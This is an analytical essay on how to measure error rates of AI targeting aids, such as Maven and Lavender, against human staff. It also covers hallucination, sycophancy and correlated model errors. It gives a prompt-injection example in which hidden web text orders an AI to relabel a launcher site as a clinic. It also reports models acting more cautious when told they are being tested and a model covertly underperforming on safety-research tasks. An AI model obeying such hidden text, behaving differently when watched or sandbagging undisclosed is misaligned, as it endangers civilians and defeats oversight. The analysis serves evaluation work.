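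On 1 March 2026, in the first days of the Iran war, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es. Nobody died. A few days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, while anonymous sources had told The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired. Despite its title, the article offers no evidence that AI was involved, and it says the public may never learn whether software or people were at fault. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that by September the Congressional Research Service had listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire, but that listing does not establish the cause.

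On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after a series of Iranian drone and missile threats. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that a full investigation was still under way two days later.

| Incident | Who made the mistake | What the inquiry found | Part played by AI |
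|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul, 2021 | Drone team and commanders | Confirmation bias, poor communication | None |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Cruiser's crew, using Aegis | Unreasonable decision, weak training | None reported; Aegis follows fixed rules |
| Three F-15Es, March 2026 | Kuwaiti forces | No published cause | Unknown |
| F-16, December 2026 | Another US aircraft | Investigation open | Unknown |

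The Kabul and Gettysburg cases show that the existing system can fail badly without AI, but not how often it does. The 2003 Patriot record, with two friendly aircraft hit in about 41,000 flights, is unusual because it includes the total number of flights. Record-keeping may also become more confusing. After the F-16 was lost, the Pentagon's spokesman announced that the department would replace "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", which he defined as covering attacks on US or allied forces. That definition would exclude a mistaken strike on a civilian family.

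### Maven against the analysts

The only public figures that compare an AI aid with people on identification come from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a Bloomberg report of February 2024. Maven did worse than the analysts on this task, although a member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

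Maven's accuracy reportedly fell below 30 per cent in bad weather, including snow. Analysts presumably do worse in snow too, but no figure for them has been published, so it is unclear whether the gap between them and Maven widened or narrowed. One fairly clear reason for Maven's drop is that its training images came largely from deserts. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that the algorithms had trouble in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A person who knows what a tank is can usually recognise one without a turret, but a classifier may need thousands of labelled pictures of wrecks to do so.

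The public accounts of this comparison don't give the number of images, the time allowed for each, or how many harmless objects each side wrongly labelled as military. The last omission is serious because such false alarms can kill civilians, and the 60 and 84 per cent figures don't measure them.

The figures also understate what Maven can do, since software can examine images that no analyst would open. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Suppose a set of images contains 1,000 launchers, and analysts have time to look at only a tenth of the set, containing 100 of them. If they identify 84 per cent correctly, they find 84 launchers, while software that identifies only 60 per cent but examines every image finds 600. The software will also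 raise false alarms in the images analysts would not have opened, and somebody has to check those alarms.

Earlier figures for Maven vary widely. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that an algorithm recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into its first combat trials in the Middle East, in December 2017. Kraus, following Manson, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Manson also reports that the first models' performance fell below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10. These figures may all be correct. The conditions certainly differed, and one figure may be the share of real objects that the software recognised while another is the share of its alerts that were right. Citing only one of them could make Maven look either good or useless.

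Newer claims are more favourable but contain no error rates. In May 2024 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who ran the agency that supplied Maven's computer vision, said that its models could "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, as quoted by Nadibaidze and colleagues. He said this three months after the report of 60 against 84 per cent, and may have had newer models or easier images in mind.

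CSIS says that Maven's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since 2024, which is plausible given how fast computer vision has advanced. But its best measurements are of speed and staffing. About 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. An official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. CSIS also says that this speed comes without any loss of "analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it cites no test of either. It is unclear whether Maven is now better or worse than analysts, because the 2024 figures are too old and there is no newer evidence.

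### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of short experiments in Las Vegas, called DASH, in which software had to work out how to strike a target that somebody had already identified. The trials did not test whether software would mistake a tanker for a launcher, but they are a rare comparison of people and machines on the same kind of problem.

The second experiment, in July and August, dealt with choosing a weapon. Six companies and one military team watched crews do the job by hand, then had about two weeks to build tools for it. Crews using the tools then competed with crews working alone. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software answered in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the trials, was more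 reserved in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the machine took about 8 seconds to produce ten plans and the operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In one kind of error, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

An AI tool that is as accurate as people can still produce many more bad plans, because it produces many more plans. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. In one case, the department says, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent. A set of 300 solutions would include 90 bad ones if 70 per cent were valid, and 30 if 90 per cent were. A crew that wrote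 three plans by hand could at least read them all. Whether the extra output helps depends on whether the software ranks its good plans first, and the public accounts include no figures on that.

The third experiment, later in 2025, produced the best result for machines in any public comparison. American, British and Canadian operators and seven teams of developers worked on larger plans that had to account for fuel, timing, routes and supporting aircraft. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article from the Air Force wing that hosted the trial.

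The gap between the machine's results and the human operators' is very large. Trained operators under time pressure produced more unworkable plans than workable ones, which casts doubt on the assumption that the existing system is sound.

The comparison is still less fair than it looks, because it sets the best software against typical people. Suppose all seven tools were equally good, with 80 per cent of their plans viable in the long run, and judges looked at 20 plans from each. There would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one tool scored 95 per cent or more by luck. Luck could not explain the whole gap between 48 and 97, but the average tool probably did worse than the headline figure. Henley's article doesn't give the average, the number of plans, or who judged them and whether they knew which plans came from a machine.

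The simulation also left out weather, which had caused problems for the software in Claude's example. Organisers added it by hand, such as by announcing that an airfield had closed. They saw no hallucinations, meaning outputs that the software made up. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an American operator who took part, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a solid starting point. Her description suggests that the aid should work alongside planners rather than replace them.

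### Lavender's 90 per cent

Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, is the best-known case of an army measuring an aid's accuracy and then relying on it. +972 Magazine reported in April 2024, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found it was right about a link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. In October 2023, about two weeks into the war, the army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

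The Israeli military denies using an AI system to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, the 90 per cent figure is the precision of the list. The estimate would be fairly solid in the narrow statistical sense, because a sample of 400 gives a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points.

The figure measures whether people had a link to Hamas, which does not make them fighters. The officers said that the system sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers because they communicated in similar ways to fighters. The people who checked the sample presumably relied on the army's files, so they would have counted any mistake in those files as correct. The sample also came from the start of the war, before most of Gaza's population had moved and many had changed phones.

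+972 Magazine doesn't report an error rate for lists that officers drew up by hand, so Lavender's 90 per cent accuracy could be better or worse than theirs. Lavender also had, in a sense, no earlier equivalent. By the same account, the army had targeted only senior commanders at home in earlier wars, after a long review of each. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, most of them junior. If 10 per cent of those were errors, that is as many as 3,700 people, nearly all of whom the old process would never have considered.

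An officer who spends twenty seconds on each name can approve 180 an hour. Checking each person's sex would remove any women on the list but almost none of the men who were there by mistake, so the final error rate would be close to the machine's. One American officer described to Manson how he agreed with Maven's detections in quick succession ("Accept. Accept. Accept."), so American officers may sometimes work in a similar way.

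### Somalia before and after Maven

Field results ought to matter more than tests because they include what goes wrong outside a laboratory. The only published attempt to compare civilian harm before and after an American AI aid arrived covers Somalia. Maven reached Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi, who works with Airwars, compared the group's records for the two years on either side. The table uses Shabibi's figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the rate per strike and the ratios are calculated from them.

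| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and 19 to the higher toll per strike. The formula for strike volume would predict this pattern for a faster aid, and Shabibi notes that Maven's purpose was to find more targets and hit them sooner.

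The higher rate of harm per strike is weaker evidence. It rose from 1 in 7 (about 9 of 64 strikes) to 1 in 5 (about 31 of 153). If the true rate had not changed, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in four.

The bigger difficulty is that other things changed besides Maven. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the rule that forces must be nearly certain they would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. According to The Intercept (2019), Amnesty International investigated several strikes from this period and concluded that the looser rules had led to fatal cases of mistaken identity. US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, rejected the findings.

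The timing suggests that the rules were the main cause. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) reports that Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, and quotes Amnesty as saying that strikes had tripled since 2016. If the 2018 figure was about three times the 2016 figure, there were roughly 16 strikes in 2016. Strikes therefore more than doubled in 2017, when Maven was absent for nearly the whole year, and rose by only about a third in 2018, after it arrived.

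Maven probably had little effect at first. Kraus reports that the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, but came to use it later with a contractor's help. The aid was therefore switched off for part of the "after" period. The "before" period is also mixed, since it includes nine months under the looser rules.

Both sides' counts have weaknesses too. Airwars depends largely on local reports, and Africa Command says the militant group al-Shabaab has forced residents to make false claims and passed off old footage as new. The military may count more of the dead as combatants when its targeting standards are relaxed.

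Shabibi says that other factors contributed and that, because the Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used AI, it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. He is firmer in claiming that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the figures support this. That lack of evidence is a real problem for those who promised that Maven would save civilians, but if Maven did prevent some mistakes, this could easily have gone unnoticed while looser rules pushed the total up.

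Error totals can leave out important details of individual strikes, such as one in Syria in October 2019. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

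If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed, which a detection test would count as a success. The mistake was believing that the men inside were a threat, and it could only happen because the software had drawn attention to them. Better detection can also protect people. Kraus writes that on another raid an algorithm detected somebody hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed.

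### The school at Minab

The Minab strike is the deadliest case in which people have blamed AI. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes Iranian and UN officials who put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children younger than 12. Other counts exceed 170. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images confirms that it had once stood inside the base.

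How the school got onto a target list is less certain. The reported failure to update the database fits the satellite images well, but much of that account, including the claim that alerts were ignored, comes from unnamed sources.

The claim that AI chose the school is conjecture, based mainly on Maven's heavy use that day. CSIS says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as would have been possible before. That makes it quite likely that the school's entry passed through Maven at some point, but it doesn't show that software proposed the target. An old database can mislead people even when no AI is involved. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after intelligence officers located the wrong building and their databases didn't show that the embassy had moved.

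If AI contributed, it more plausibly did so by speeding up targeting. With ten times as many targets in a day, staff had less time to look at each, and one look at a recent image might have been enough to notice a playground. This too is a guess until somebody shows how long the staff spent on the school and whether they would have spent longer without Maven. If the report about the ignored alerts is right, the software may have done better than the people. The same strike could therefore count as an AI error, a human error that AI made more likely, or an error that software caught and people let through. Someone with the nomination record, the time stamps and the log of alerts could tell which it was.

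### Data that would isolate the aid's effect

A before-and-after count of civilian deaths also reflects everything else that changed between the two periods, including the rules, the enemy, the commanders and how hard monitors were looking. Deaths are also so unevenly spread that a single strike can decide the result. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report to Congress accepting that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians in total. That is more than the minimum toll Airwars recorded for all 217 strikes in Somalia over four years. If two such attacks happened to fall in the same period, the comparison would provide almost no information about the aid.

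Comparing units that had Maven with units that didn't solves part of the problem. Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, including at least eight in Afghanistan, so for a while some units had it and others didn't, under much the same rules. Suppose the share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from 14 to 20 per cent at sites that received Maven, and from 14 to 19 per cent at similar sites still waiting for it. The looser rules and everything else would account for about 5 points of the rise and Maven for about 1, whereas someone looking only at the Somali figures would attribute 6 points to Maven.

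The two groups would have to be reasonably alike, and the first sites may not have been typical. Colin Carroll, who worked on integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that the risks of getting something wrong there were not as high. If the Pentagon sent untried software to places where mistakes mattered less to it, those places might have had worse records even without the software. Drawing lots to decide which units get the next version first would remove that problem. It would add little difficulty, since an army can rarely equip everyone on the same day.

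Identification errors are easier to measure when the aid runs silently alongside analysts. The analysts work as usual while the aid processes the same images, and nobody sees its answers until the analysts have given theirs. Independent investigators later establish what each object was. They have to include a sample of the objects that both the analysts and the aid rejected, because an army that investigates only what it bombs won't find out which targets it missed. This method compares the analysts and the aid in the same weather, against the same enemy and under the same rules, without putting anybody at extra risk.

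For real strikes, the records would have to include at least:

- whether a person or a program first proposed the target, and which version of the program
- what label and score the staff saw, how long they looked, and what else they checked
- the rules of engagement in force and the number of civilians the planners expected to harm
- what investigators later found at the site, including after strikes that nobody complained about
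- the nominations that staff rejected, and why

The Pentagon probably already has much of the data needed to compare strikes on targets found by software with strikes on targets found by analysts. In its public demonstrations, a Maven user selects a target that the software has detected, compares the available weapons, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Software that handles all these steps can record them. The Pentagon could then publish how many strikes began with a machine's detection and how many of those hit the wrong people, and the same two figures for targets that analysts found themselves. It could do so without revealing any target's location.

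## Do large models fail in ways that an average hides?

Software and analysts can have the same error rate and still pose very different dangers. A language model that is wrong 2 per cent of the time might spread its mistakes thinly, make nearly all of them in cities, or make the same mistake at every headquarters on the same morning. If the Pentagon published how many strikes began with a machine's detection and how many of those went wrong, the figures would not reveal these patterns, because they would give only one error rate for software and another for analysts.

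### Knowing the law and following it

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 shared the top score, 95.4 per cent. One question asks what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians, and the right answer requires both proportionality and precautions.

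GPT-4o did much worse when it had to act. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each crisis, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from talks to strikes on hospitals and refugee camps. GPT-4o attacked at least one civilian target in about a third of its runs, Gemini 2.5 in 16.7 per cent and Llama 3.1 in 66.7 per cent.

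Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9 civilian strikes per run, but all of them occurred in five of its 30 runs, which averaged more than five each. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 per run, and the 20 runs in which it attacked civilian targets also averaged about five each. The gap between the two models' averages therefore comes almost entirely from how many runs included civilian strikes. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose as the crises went on, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that a test with a single question would have missed.

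These rates don't predict what the models would do in a headquarters. Half of the 30 actions were strikes, which Drinkall admits may have encouraged aggression, and no officers played the same crises for comparison.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest public test to real staff work. The researchers built scenarios from 136 conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to draft a plan for each scenario. Experts in military law wrote checklists, and three language models marked the plans against them. Legal compliance is the share of legal constraints a model respected. Plan quality, scored from 0 to 1, covers the choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops.

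| Model | Legal compliance | Plan quality, open country | Plan quality, cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Three small models | 31.0–38.5% | 0.33–0.39 | 0.11–0.16 |

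Every model planned worse in cities, where mistakes endanger the most civilians. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused one set in the former Soviet Union. An aid with a low average refusal rate, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 10.3 per cent, might therefore be useless in a particular war.

The marking is a weak point. All three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each agreed with the human experts on 25, an error rate of about 7 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on 23. That 7 per cent is close to the violation rate of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke the law in 8 per cent of the cases where it could have. A majority vote of the three judges may be more accurate than any one of them, but the marking is still too rough to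 rank the best models with much confidence.

Li and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2026, and Drinkall tested older models. Neither study covers newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4, or any model from xAI, although the Pentagon uses xAI's models in Maven. The newest models would probably score higher, but nobody has published results on these tests for them or for human staff.

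### Details that nobody reported

Suppose an officer asks a model to summarise reports on the warehouse with the missile launcher. No report mentions guards, but the summary says there are two at the gate. This is called a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of development. A model first learns to produce likely text, and where it cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, some of that text will be false. Developers then tune and rank models with tests that usually give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On average, a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right earns a quarter of a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

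Training on human ratings can make this worse. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so models learn to sound certain.

Accuracy alone does not show how often a model invents answers, so Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) also reports a hallucination rate. This is the share of the questions a model fails to get right that it answers wrongly, rather than answering partially or admitting that it doesn't know. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, but Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent. Suppose two models each answer 60 questions in 100 correctly, but one has a hallucination rate of 4 per cent and the other 50 per cent. The first gives one or two false answers and the second gives 20. An officer is much safer with the first, because a gap in a summary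 prompts someone to look for the missing fact, whereas an invented fact does not.

The low rate for Gemini 4 Argon suggests that developers can greatly reduce this fault. But the test covers facts that a model recalls from memory, which is a different task from summarising intelligence reports. When Li and colleagues deleted 40 per cent of the sentences in their scenarios, the plan quality of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and when they deleted 60 per cent it fell to 0.52. The models often based the plan on whatever was left, for instance by comparing troop numbers after the passages about civilians had been deleted, and did not reliably become more cautious or ask for more information.

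Older automation can also report things that aren't there, as Patriot did with its ghost tracks. Analysts fill gaps with assumptions too, but a colleague can ask an analyst where the detail about the two guards came from, and the analyst usually knows. Developers can make a model's statements partly traceable by having it cite a report for each one, provided somebody checks the citations.

### Wording and expectations

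A language model's answer depends on the exact wording of the request, and usually on a random element as well, unlike the output of fixed-rule automation. "Is this a launcher?" and "What else could this be?" may lead to different conclusions about the same image.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Half of the requests began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". This sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's rating fell, by between 5 and 27 points.

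The sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. The chance of success had the largest influence in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence in 12 with it. This was mostly because success counted for less, and there was no clear sign that the models as a group gave more weight to civilians. The experiment was about starting wars rather than choosing targets, but it suggests that an official safety test could make a model look more careful than it would be in a headquarters. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some tasks when they were presented as safety research, and that the model did not disclose this.

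Careful wording can also improve a model's behaviour. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested a small model, Mistral 7B, in a 14-day war game. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Lowering its randomness setting cut the average by 48 per cent and narrowed the range of scores from about 1–12 to about 1–5. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Results from one small model are weak evidence for that conclusion, but an army could standardise the wording of routine requests. This is harder in Maven, where users build their own applications and presumably write many of the instructions.

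Decades of psychological experiments on framing have shown that people are sensitive to wording too. If an army tested the model with twenty wordings and its analysts with only one, the comparison would be biased against the model.

A request can also reveal the answer the user expects. Human raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), so training on their ratings teaches models to agree. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) calls Microsoft's Copilot a "yes man" that treated any military use as realistic as long as somebody asked about it.

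Suppose an officer believes that a van belongs to a militia and asks the model to confirm it. If officers are right about 95 vans in 100, a model that always agrees with them will also be right about 95, but it is useless as a check because it catches none of their five mistakes. An independent model that is right only 80 per cent of the time would catch four of the five, although it would also wrongly reject 19 correct identifications.

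Older automation doesn't have this fault, since a radar's classification doesn't depend on what the operator hopes to see. Human staff do have it, as the Kabul strike showed. Testers could measure how far an officer's opinion sways the model by giving it the same images three times, once with a correct opinion, once with a wrong one and once with none.

### Text written by the enemy

A language model receives the officer's request and the documents as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from the rest. An enemy can exploit this by hiding instructions in a document, which is called prompt injection. For example, they might add a line in white letters to a local web page, telling any AI that reads it to describe the warehouse yard as a children's clinic. The officer would see only the summary, and the launcher would drop off the list.

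None of the military benchmarks above tested hidden orders. Li and colleagues came closest when they replaced some of the facts in their scenarios with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. The plan quality of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.84 to 0.48 when 40 per cent of the facts were replaced, much further than when the same share of the text was missing. The models tended to pick one version and ignore the conflict. This was a harsh test, and human planners might have done badly too.

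A large model may obey an order that an enemy has hidden in the text it reads. Other deceptions, such as decoys, fool both radars and classifiers, and people can be fooled too. In 1943 the German high command believed false invasion plans that British intelligence had planted on a corpse. But a German analyst who believed those plans would not have obeyed an order hidden in them. An average error rate is nearly worthless for judging the risk from hidden orders, because they cause no errors in a test without an enemy. Once an enemy finds a phrase that works, the error rate could be close to 100 per cent. The same phrase would probably work at every headquarters that used the model.

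### One model and a hundred crews

Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a hypothetical targeting model that encounters a friendly army's Soviet-designed T-72 tank. Because the model was trained on enemy T-72s, it labels the tank hostile with 89 per cent confidence. The article argues that such a fault would appear at every site running the same model, whereas the fault in the 2003 Tornado shootdown lay in a single battery. This overstates the difference, since other batteries presumably used the same overly broad missile criteria. Shared software has always produced shared errors, but one language model may now summarise reports, label vehicles and draft plans for thousands of users.

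Suppose an ally brings an ambiguous new type of vehicle to the front, and 100 crews each have to identify one. If the crews err independently 2 per cent of the time, about two of them will get it wrong. If all 100 instead use one model, which errs on 1 per cent of vehicle types and always gives the same answer for the same type, they will all get it wrong if this type is one of those it misidentifies.

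| | 100 independent crews | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per vehicle type | 2 | 1 |
| Types on which nobody errs | 13% | 99% |
| Types on which ten or more err | about 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Types on which all 100 err | practically none | 1 in 100 |

Over 1,000 vehicle types, crews working alone make about 2,000 errors and the model makes about 1,000. The model makes no errors on most types, but on one type in 100, every crew using it fires on a friend. If each error does the same harm, the model is clearly better. An army might still prefer the crews working alone, because occasionally losing two friendly vehicles is a familiar accident, while losing 100 in a day could decide a battle or break an alliance.

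Shared errors also make a second opinion less useful. Suppose a commander requires two crews to agree before firing. If each crew is wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 2,500 times (0.02 × 0.02). If both crews use the same model, which is wrong 1% of the time, the second will repeat the first's errors, and both will be wrong once in 100 times. The model makes half as many errors as a single crew, but two crews using it will both be wrong 25 times as often as two independent crews.

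Real crews are not fully independent, since they share manuals, databases and sometimes false radar tracks. Different models are not independent either. For two sources that are each wrong with probability *p*, and whose errors have a correlation of *r*:

chance that both are wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two sources each err 2 per cent of the time and their errors are uncorrelated, the second catches 98 per cent of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.2 it catches 78 per cent, and with a correlation of 0.77 only about 23 per cent.

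*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier work that typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is loose, because the human figures come from other research and because an event that nobody expects makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Errors in recognising vehicles may also be less correlated than errors in forecasting. Still, the study suggests that models from three companies give less independent judgments than three people would.

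Evidence from a much larger group of models supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models, most of them tested on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. If that trend has continued, the Pentagon's switch from one supplier to several may have added less protection than it seems.

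In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether a model that gets one question wrong tends to miss others that need the same knowledge. Across 24 models, Ali found little sign of this beyond differences in overall skill. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which came from one very small model. A model's mistake about one ambiguous vehicle might therefore be a poor guide to which others it will get wrong. Ali's finding is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, because two models can give the same wrong answer to one question without both lacking knowledge of the whole subject.

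For a commander who wants a second opinion, the most useful measure is probably the one in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). Each model answers every question five times. Among pairs of answers, one from each model, with at least one wrong, the measure is the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

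Using one algorithm everywhere also has advantages. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue, mainly about hiring, that faults are easier to find and remove when every decision comes from one source. The same might hold for targeting. Once someone noticed that the model mislabelled the ally's vehicles, one update could correct it everywhere, while retraining 100 crews would take months. But this helps only if crews learn of the error before they act on it, and 100 crews could all fire within a few minutes.

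Hedden and Raghavan also show that combining several algorithms into one can do at least as well as using them separately, although they doubt whether this is practical. The combination works best if the algorithms fail on different cases. This is possible in principle because, according to research that *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews, equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases. An army would have to choose models that disagree with each other as well as score well, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this gets harder as models improve.

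### Summaries and plans

These comparisons all assume that someone can establish the right answer. That is usually possible for a tank, because whether it was a T-72 is a factual question that an investigator can answer by inspecting the wreck.

A summary is harder to mark because two good analysts would summarize the same forty reports differently, and which facts matter depends on the decision that follows. Testers can check part of it by comparing every statement with the reports, as Artificial Analysis does in a test of legal work that gives no credit to a document containing a serious fabrication. They can also ask experts to list facts that any summary must include, such as a school next door. But the list contains only what the experts thought of, and a summary could include every item and still mislead by mentioning the school only in its last line.

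Recommended plans are harder to judge than identifications. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct answer. Identifying a launcher is a puzzle, but choosing the best plan for striking it may be a mystery. Suppose a model recommends striking the launcher at dawn, and the strike fails because the launcher left at midnight. The plan may still have been the best one available. Another plan may succeed only because a sentry fell asleep. Nobody can rerun the night with the other plan, and a simulation doesn't solve the problem, because its designers have to assume how the enemy would have reacted.

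Judges can compare plans without knowing who wrote them, but this measures what the judges like. If they prefer confident, fluent text, as the raters who train models often do, a language model has an advantage unrelated to how well its plan would work against the enemy. Checklists help by replacing the question "Is this a good plan?" with narrower ones that have answers, such as whether the plan spares the hospital. In the check on 27 scenarios, model judges agreed with the human experts 89 per cent of the time with a checklist and 71 per cent without one. However, a bad plan can still pass every item on a checklist.

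There are no agreed correct answers for judging plans, whether a model or human staff wrote them. Neither side has an error rate, so nobody can claim that the model plans better than the staff. It would still be unfair to reject a model's plans for that reason alone, because commanders have always relied on staff plans with the same limitation.

### A comparison of more than averages

A defender of the comparative standard can accept most of this and reply that the problem is the use of an average. Horowitz's test is that a new system should be as good as or better than the old one, which doesn't require comparing averages. Testers could compare error rates in each kind of terrain, worst and typical results, the spread of results across different wordings, and how often many units fail together. They could also count invented facts separately, plant wrong opinions and hidden orders in the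 test material, and give the existing staff the same tests.

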